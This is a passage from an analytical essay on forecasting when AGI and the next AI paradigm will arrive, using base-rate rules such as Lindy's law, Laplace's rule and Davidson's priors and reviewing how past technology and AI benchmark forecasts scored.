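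AI forecasters, too, know more than the date of the transformer, including roughly how long it takes to train a model or design a chip, how many people are working on alternatives, and when earlier advances happened. Lindy's law alone ignores this information and can give very odd results. In 2009, 42 years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of 42 years for the next advance on Alexander's list, but modern deep learning arrived a year later. In 2011, it would have given a median wait of one year, but the transformer arrived six years later.

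The rule is still a useful starting point for someone with almost no information, and more dates should improve the estimate. Errors in both directions should be expected, because the rule is designed only to be too high half the time and too low half the time. Ord shows that this balance holds even for human lifespans, where the rule is very inaccurate. It predicts that a baby will live a few more months and a 90-year-old another 90 years.

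### Counting several landmarks

A forecaster with a list of past breakthroughs can estimate their arrival rate, the expected number per year. The difficulty is to allow for uncertainty about that rate when the list is short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, work out how to do this. If the true rate is *k*, the chance of seeing *n* events in *s* years is proportional to *k*^*n* e^(−*ks*). They combine this with an initial weight of 1/*k* on each rate, which they choose because it gives the same answer whether one measures time in days or in decades. Averaging over the rates then gives

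chance of no event in the next *t* years = (*s* / (*s* + *t*))^*n*.

If the forecaster starts the observation period at an event, that event doesn't count toward *n*, since the period was bound to include it. For example, Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Starting from the 2010 earthquake leaves two events in the 12 years to 2022, and Sevilla and Erdil calculate a 62% chance of another by 2030. Using only the date of the last earthquake gives 52%.

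Alexander's list of landmarks on the way to today's LLMs has neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. Suppose the clock starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Five landmarks followed in 70 years, so the chance of another within five years is

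1 − (70/75)^5 = 29%.

If the clock starts in 2010 instead, three landmarks followed in 16 years, and the chance is

1 − (16/21)^3 = 56%.

The estimates also depend on the initial weights. Treating all rates as equally likely at the start, as in the derivation of Gott's formula, adds one to the exponent and raises the two estimates to 34% and 66%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a similar adjustment, but warn that it makes forecasts aggressive when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

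### If AGI needs more than one

All these estimates are for landmarks of any kind. The next one might be unrelated to what AGI requires, and AGI might require more than one. If breakthroughs arrive independently at a steady rate of 3 per 16 years, the pace since 2010, the expected number in five years is about 0.94. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random arrivals, then gives the chance of each count.

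| Landmarks needed | Chance of at least that many within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 4 years |
| 2 | 24% | 9 years |
| 3 | 7% | 14 years |

The 61% is higher than the earlier 56% because this calculation treats the rate as known. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate changes the three probabilities to 56%, 24% and 9%. This uncertainty makes both long periods without discoveries and clusters of discoveries more likely.

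The drop from 61% to 7% is probably the most useful result here for someone who thinks today's methods are missing several things. A person who believes AGI needs continual learning, a better kind of world model and a third idea that nobody has had yet should expect a much longer wait than a person who believes it needs only continual learning, even if they agree about how often breakthroughs happen. The chance of a useful landmark in five years would also fall, from 61% to 27%, if only one landmark in three supplied something AGI needs.

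The calculation assumes that breakthroughs are independent, which they often aren't. Reasoning models were built on LLMs, which were built on deep learning. One discovery can make the next much easier, which would shorten the wait for the second and third. The ideas may also have to come in a particular order, so that nobody can make progress on the later ones until someone has found the first.

### Which landmarks belong on the list

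The method's biggest weakness is its list of breakthroughs. Alexander compiled his in 2026, when everyone knew which ideas had led to LLMs. It leaves out the 1986 work on backpropagation but includes training on human feedback, which many researchers would regard as a useful refinement rather than a breakthrough. A stricter forecaster might count only deep learning and the transformer, since Alexander himself uses those two to measure the size of a paradigm shift. The formula gives quite different answers depending on which breakthroughs are counted.

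| Landmarks counted | Number and period | Chance of another within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and the transformer | 2 in 70 years | 13% |
| The transformer only | 1 in 16 years | 24% |
| Alexander's list from 1956 | 5 in 70 years | 29% |
| The same, plus backpropagation | 6 in 70 years | 34% |
| Alexander's list from 2010 | 3 in 16 years | 56% |

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases that supply the base rate, therefore matters more than the mathematics. Several of these rows are defensible. Starting in 2010 makes sense if AI research has become a different sort of activity, with far more people, money and compute. But a forecaster who starts there is also choosing a period because it had many breakthroughs, which will tend to make the estimated base rate too high.

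Hindsight has the opposite effect on the last few years of the list. Attention was already in use in translation in 2014, but nobody could have known how much it would matter. Someone may have published the next landmark in 2025 without anyone recognizing it yet. The smaller advances on the list are all recent. Progress could have sped up, or small advances could look like landmarks when they are new and drop off the list later. The same list written in 2046 might well have a single entry for the chatbots of 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024.

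The list also omits important ideas that led to something other than LLMs. That makes sense for a history of LLMs, but it is an odd choice for predicting what could replace them, because the next paradigm might come from a branch of AI missing from the list.

### Harder ideas and more people looking for them

A constant arrival rate is a strong assumption. The number of breakthroughs per year is the number of researchers multiplied by the breakthroughs each produces per year, and neither stays the same for long.

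The best-known evidence that research gets harder is an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), this means research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that would halve it roughly every ten years.

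Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to this reading because it finds it odd to treat every doubling as the same amount of progress. After about 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling had to add another 32 million times the original density. It is hardly surprising that this takes more people than the first doubling did. The objection is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it matters less to a forecaster, who needs to know whether the same kind of advance keeps arriving at the same pace and how many people that takes.

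Alexander thinks that growing numbers of researchers usually cancel out the increasing difficulty of research, so the time between advances stays about the same. Moore's law is a fairly good example of this. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because the industry kept hiring. He adds that AI has gained researchers faster than any earlier scientific field, and he expects the next paradigm to come sooner, if anything, than Lindy's law predicts. But if the number of researchers levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, breakthroughs will slow down.

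Over five years, falling research productivity makes a fairly small difference. Suppose the rate starts at 3 landmarks per 16 years, and productivity falls by 6.8% a year with no increase in researchers. The chance of at least one landmark within five years is then 55%, compared with 61% if the rate stays constant. If the number of researchers instead grows fast enough to raise the rate by 10% a year, the chance is about 70%. The 6.8% figure comes from semiconductors and may not apply to AI, and nobody has measured the productivity of research into new paradigms. Improvement in chips is mostly incremental, and breakthroughs may get harder at a different rate.

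AI systems that do research could have a much bigger effect. If they immediately doubled the rate of landmarks, the chance of at least one within five years would rise to 85%, and the chance of at least three would rise from 7% to 29%. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 make this hard to dismiss, but it is less clear that such systems will be as good at finding new ways to build AI. A computer can check a proof quickly, but showing that a new training method works at scale requires training large models with it, and companies have limited compute for testing ideas, most of which will fail.

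One can also question Gott's assumption that we are at a random moment in the wait. A commenter on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that more people ask when AGI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, a randomly chosen asker is likely to be near the end of the wait, and the median asker is just one doubling time away from AGI. This argument is ingenious but not very convincing, because it assumes that interest will keep growing until AGI arrives, and interest in AI has surged and collapsed before.

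### Davidson's estimate for 2036

The most thorough attempt to estimate when AGI will arrive using this kind of reasoning is now more than five years old. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns only how many people are working on AI, how much compute they are using, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked how likely this person should think it, in 2021, that AGI will arrive by 2036. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

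He began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised two centuries earlier. Under this rule, something that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Treating each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Gott's formula also gives 20%, based on 64 years elapsed and 16 more to 2036.

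Davidson thought this was much too high, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the first trial. By that rule, the founders of AI would have had an even chance of building AGI within a year and a 10 in 11 chance of doing so within ten years. He replaced the 50% with a much smaller number, 1/*X*. In his preferred version, the chance of success after *n* failed years is 1/(*X* + *n*).

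He based *X* on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000. An *X* of 300 gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rose to 8% when he redefined a trial as a certain percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and to 15% when he defined it as a percentage increase in the compute used to train the largest systems. Both estimates were higher because he expected research and compute to grow very quickly, so the next 16 years would contain far more than 16 years' worth of trials. He then combined the approaches, gave an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at a central estimate of about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

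In Davidson's preferred version, *X* is roughly the number of years within which AGI would have had an even chance of arriving, as judged at the start. A reader can therefore disagree with the figure of 300 years without imagining a "first trial" at building AGI. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the report, called the framework useless because they thought the idea of a first trial made no sense, and indeed nobody made a clear-cut attempt in 1956 that either worked or didn't. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a more serious problem with Laplace's rule, which is that the trials aren't alike. Technology improves, so a year of research in 2020 had a better chance of producing AGI than a year in 1960. Counting compute and researchers deals with part of this problem.

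Davidson presented his 8% as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence, and a great deal has emerged since. Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that average forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 within a five-year period. Over a similar period, a model based only on how long efforts have gone without success would have lowered the chance of AGI by a given date. With *X* at 300, six more years of failure reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to under 3%.

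The calendar model is expected to do this, because it leaves out what AI systems can do, which is the evidence that changed people's minds. Any estimate of the next breakthrough that relies only on the dates of earlier ones has the same limitation, since it treats a year in which researchers got nowhere the same as a year in which they nearly succeeded. Looking at the evidence directly has not produced a narrow estimate either. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median for AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science, but said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

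## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

Researchers have checked several large collections of old technology forecasts against what happened later. For forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead, they report success rates from 14% to 76%, a range largely due to their different definitions of success. Forecasters who extended a measured trend usually did better than those who relied on expert opinion, and forecasts about computing did better than most. Both results are encouraging for anyone who expects AGI to come from incremental progress, but they don't show how well anyone can forecast a breakthrough.

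### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant it had not happened yet, and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

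Kahn and Wiener correctly forecast inexpensive worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellites that broadcast directly to people's homes, but they were wrong about human hibernation lasting months or years and about mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted their 100 forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. Albright argues that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. This is plausible, but Albright proposed it after the fact and based it on a single list.

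Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations, an ambiguous statement. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers what they probably meant from a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener offered to bet on those at even money, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities of up to 83%. They must therefore have thought each of the main 100 was more than 83% likely, but fewer than half came true. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of the answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question are right about 70–80% of the time.

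It is harder to say whether 45% was a good score. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, and some of the innovations, such as business computing, were fairly easy to predict.

### Accuracy by method and horizon

The US Department of Defense paid for a larger series of studies to learn which kinds of forecast to trust. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

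*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, under this rule, 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further ahead. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of the forecasts, and only the method and the length of the forecast period made a significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when something would happen, but experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

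Carie Mullins, one of Fye's coauthors, had already extended the work in a 2012 report. Her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than longer-term ones. The team also tried to build a model to predict which forecasts would be reliable, but failed.

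In 2018 Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, which also covered subjects such as population and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, verified 435 of them, using the same 30% rule. These are the results for the main methods:

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 38 of 80 | 48% |
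| Describing a trend without numbers | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Expert opinion looks very unreliable in the table, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Some of them were odd, such as the prediction that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Half of the numerical forecasts concerned the growth of urban and rural populations, which is probably easier to predict than new technology. So it is hard to tell how much of the difference in accuracy is due to the method.

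Mullins's conclusion that every method beat random guessing is too generous. Mullins calculated that guessing would succeed 21% of the time, but the experts' success rate was 17% after Mullins removed some outliers, and the statistical test showed only that they were not clearly worse than guessing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019), who commissioned the follow-up, is not convinced by its random-guess baseline either.

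Unlike the earlier studies, the follow-up found that longer forecasts were no less accurate. About a third succeeded at ten years, at 11 to 20 years, and at more than 20. But the 30% rule allows more years of error for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast has a six-year window and a 30-year forecast has an 18-year window, a difference that would matter to someone planning for AGI.

Muehlhauser concludes that these old forecasts teach us little. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, and many of the forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast, for example, put "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable."

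### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the predictions from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, with partial credit in between. A prediction counted as true if the technology was for sale, was in at least experimental use, or had passed its qualification tests anywhere in the world by 2020. The average score was 0.76.

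This is much higher than Fye and colleagues' 14%, mostly because Kott and Perconti didn't penalize early arrivals. Suppose someone in 2000 predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and it was ready in 2008. Kott and Perconti would score the prediction as true, while Fye and colleagues would score it as a failure because the vehicle did not arrive between 2014 and 2026. The 0.76 measures how often a predicted technology existed by a given date, and is weak evidence of how well the forecasters judged when it would appear.

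The subject may also have been fairly easy to predict. Major weapons often take about two decades to develop, so some of the predictions probably described work that had already begun. As in Albright's study, information technology was more predictable than the rest. Predictions about sensing, communication, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

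Kott and Perconti admit that their study, like others of its kind, has a more serious weakness. It scored only the predictions that forecasters had written down and did not count important technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster could get all 81 predictions right and still miss the one technology that decides a war. When forecasting breakthroughs, this error matters most, and it cannot be detected by scoring a list of predictions. One would have to start from a list of technologies that turned out to be important and check whether anybody had predicted them.

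### Extending a cost trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoid many of these problems by forecasting only one thing, the cost of a technology. Their model assumes that costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each year, with random good and bad years on top. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*,

where *μ* is the average yearly change, or drift, and *n* is the year's random shock. Mathematicians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks are permanent. After a bad year the cost starts falling again from its new, higher level, and does not return to the old line.

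To forecast *τ* years ahead, they start from the latest cost and add *τ* times the average change over the past *m* years. This can go wrong because new shocks will accumulate, and because the estimated drift will be slightly wrong and the mistake grows every year. The expected squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

When forecasts are based on five years of past changes, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. With 33 years of changes, the 20-year error is between five and six times the one-year error.

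Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Starting from each possible year, they used only the previous few years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than the simplest version of the formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After correcting for this, Farmer and Lafond could estimate fairly accurately how often errors of a given size would occur, which is not possible with any of the lists of predictions.

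Solar panels are the main example. In 2013 they cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. The model's median forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20, and it gives about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much as in 2013. By 2024 they had already fallen to around 10 cents, which is below the median forecast for 2030 but well within the range.

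The test was a little easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. One of them was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, although experts kept predicting costs about a third of what they turned out to be. More information about a technology does not necessarily make forecasts much better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests a rival method that also uses the amount produced so far, and it is only slightly more accurate. When one method makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one.

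### Why inventions are harder to forecast

A cost trend combines many small advances, so some of the luck cancels out. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 small improvements in the next ten years, each arriving independently. The real number will very probably be between 80 and 120. If the forecaster instead expects one big invention in ten years, there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. Even if the forecaster knows the average rate equally well in both cases, the outcome is much harder to predict when the expected number is one.

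Forecasters also need past prices before they can extend a cost trend. In 1950 there were none for practical solar cells, because Bell Labs didn't build the first one until 1954. Every technology in Farmer and Lafond's data already existed when the record began, so their success doesn't show whether forecasters can predict which new technologies will appear.

Once a trend exists, however, a forecaster can sometimes predict its course without foreseeing the inventions that will continue it. Farmer and Lafond's data include several sudden changes of trend, and the forecasts were still useful. If past breakthroughs helped produce the trend in AI performance, extending it assumes that breakthroughs will continue at about the same rate. The forecast would fail badly if they stopped, or if one was much bigger than any before.

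### Sudden jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for advances big enough to break a trend. To compare fields as different as bridges and explosives, it measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new record − value expected from the old trend) / yearly progress on the old trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events in which progress clearly jumped more than a century ahead of the previous trend, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. For example, if the length of the longest bridge had been growing by 5 meters a year, a new bridge 500 meters longer than the trend predicted would be a 100-year jump. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms.

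The ten had different causes. Nuclear weapons (1945), the first transatlantic telegraph cable (1858) and a ceramic superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones (1987) all relied on new science or a new principle. The steamship *Great Eastern* (1858), the George Washington Bridge (1931) and probably the Pyramid of Djoser in ancient Egypt were mainly attempts to build something much bigger than before. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic (1919) and the first intercontinental missile (1958) crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been improving gradually, but once one could cover the whole distance, the fastest crossing fell from days to about 16 hours. The others were a better telegraph cable, which the *Great Eastern* laid in 1866, and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of 1918 whose shells flew higher than anything launched before.

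Performance can jump without a breakthrough, and a breakthrough may not produce large gains right away. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, for example, covered 120 feet, which was too short to be useful for travel.

We cannot tell from these numbers how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked where jumps seemed likely. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the search began with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous. Even so, results varied a lot between trends. Its *Historical Continuity of Progress* reports no jump of more than ten years in the performance of particle accelerators, but six in the altitude of man-made objects since 1783.

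Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look enormous in slow fields. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports AI Impacts' estimate that nuclear weapons were worth about 6,000 years of earlier progress, which partly reflects how slowly explosives had improved until then. The same measure makes jumps in AI look small, because training compute grows about fourfold a year. A ten-year jump would have to be worth about a million times as much compute, so an advance could be very important for policy and still measure as only a small jump.

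### Rutherford, Szilard and the Wright brothers

Nuclear energy is also the most famous case of an expert dismissing something that soon happened. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and was annoyed by it. He later recalled realizing how atoms might be made to supply power. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could split two more atoms, and so on in a chain reaction.

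Szilard didn't know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction, so Rutherford's prediction did not fail within a day, as people sometimes say. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium atoms split, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in December 1942. Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933. Physicists were firing protons at atoms, and nearly all of them missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. He was wrong to generalize from the known method to every possible one. He may have been less certain in private. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

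Wilbur Wright underestimated how soon his own work would succeed. In the summer of 1901, he and Orville tested a new glider that produced far less lift than they had calculated, and Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. They flew on December 17, 1903. The remark comes from a 1908 speech in which Wilbur joked that he had avoided all predictions ever since, so he may have embellished the wording.

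Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used the Wright case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The title refers to an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a waiting room. Three quarters of the people who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react. He argued that nothing would do this for AGI, because important technologies often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people building them.

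His other main example is Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a forecaster gives events a 10% chance, as Fermi did this one, about one in ten of them should happen.

The usual objection is that striking misses are a selected sample. Muehlhauser complains that people argue for or against the possibility of long-range forecasting by listing a few famous successes or failures. Experts who correctly said that something was fifty years away tend to be forgotten. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He argued that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two or fifty years away, so the feeling is poor evidence that the solution is far off. He did not claim that things predicted to take fifty years usually take two.

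A few cases show that this can happen, so a planner should not rule out an early breakthrough just because experts cannot see how to make one. But so few cases cannot show how often it happens. Larger collections of forecasts suggest that experts err in both directions. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long something would take. Of 58 expert forecasts that Mullins analyzed in 2018, 19 had come true at some point, on average about six years earlier than predicted, and the other 39 had not come true.

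### Predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of predictions about AGI itself is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, and 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI. The most common date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They concluded that the experts contradicted each other, and that expert predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

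Armstrong and Sotala compared how far ahead experts and non-experts placed the arrival of AGI. AGI had not arrived by 2012, so they could say only that the predictions whose dates had passed were wrong, and could not measure the accuracy of the rest. Their comparison therefore does not prove that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting AGI, though many people cite it as proof.

That comparison was itself faulty because the published data did not identify who was an expert, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in 2016. The analysis had relied on a column about how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one option. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts grouped the predictions by the person's field instead, people working on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers, though this does not show which group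 is right.

The data also have weaknesses that reanalysis can't fix. The predictions come from people who chose to publish them, and someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 200 years or has no idea. Armstrong and Sotala also had to reduce each prediction to a single date, even when the forecaster had given a range or defined human-level AI slightly differently. A survey that asked everyone in a field the same question would avoid most of these problems, but nobody could score its answers yet either. As Sarma and colleagues note, AGI forecasting still has no resolved forecasts to check calibration against, so the available test is how well people have predicted narrower advances in AI.

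## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Researchers have scored several large sets of forecasts about narrower advances in AI that have come due since 2021. Most concern benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers compare their models. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 badly underestimated progress on several benchmarks. A different group, forecasting the results for 2025, did much better, but reasoning models already existed when it made its forecasts, so it was projecting further progress from a method it knew about.

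### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind had to assign probabilities across a range of possible scores.

One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The result was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. But progress was slower than they expected in recognizing images altered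 to fool the network.

In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. AI reached that score in one year instead of four. Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of the miss. But Samotsvety, a team Steinhardt chose for its good record and paid about $2,500, worked without that limit and gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

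The highest score came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Benchmark records rise in jumps, so the same forecast can look good or terrible depending on the exact deadline.

Google made Minerva by training an existing LLM further on mathematical text. The model wrote out its reasoning, attempted each problem many times, and gave its most common answer. Researchers already knew all of these techniques, so the contest's biggest surprise to forecasters was probably incremental progress.

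Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt published his own forecasts and his reasons for them in July 2022. In June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better still. The Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining two published advances should give about 74%.

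Steinhardt had also listed the sources he expected to drive improvement on MATH. He identified most of them but forgot that bigger models would also train on more data. He took this as a reminder to include an "other" category when adding up possible causes. This is a practical way to allow for ideas the forecaster hasn't thought of when predicting a benchmark score, though two good forecasts are not much evidence that it works.

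### The 2022 tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in earlier contests. By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened on four questions about AI:

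| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. On the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

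The experts look much better than the superforecasters in this table, but the four results are not independent, because all four are mostly explained by LLMs improving faster than expected. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

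The olympiad question is the closest these records come to a scored forecast of a breakthrough nobody had yet described. The systems that reached the gold standard in 2025 relied on reasoning training, which no company had shown in public in 2022. A forecaster could have given the event a decent probability only by trusting the general trend or by allowing for an unknown method. The example is imperfect because reasoning training may not have been necessary. In 2024, Google DeepMind had come within a point of gold with a system that instead wrote its proofs in a formal language.

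The tournament also shows how poorly an average score can measure the ability to anticipate breakthroughs. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who never expects a breakthrough will score well on such questions until one happens.

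The most accurate participants also did not share a view about the long term. Short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with beliefs about each of the long-term risks, so a planner can't yet use people's records on benchmark questions to decide whose AGI forecasts to trust. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

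### The Millennium Prize question

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). An early question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved when the survey began. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the panel gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. For 2030 the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

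On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute over credit makes little difference to the forecast, since AI agents produced the proof either way.

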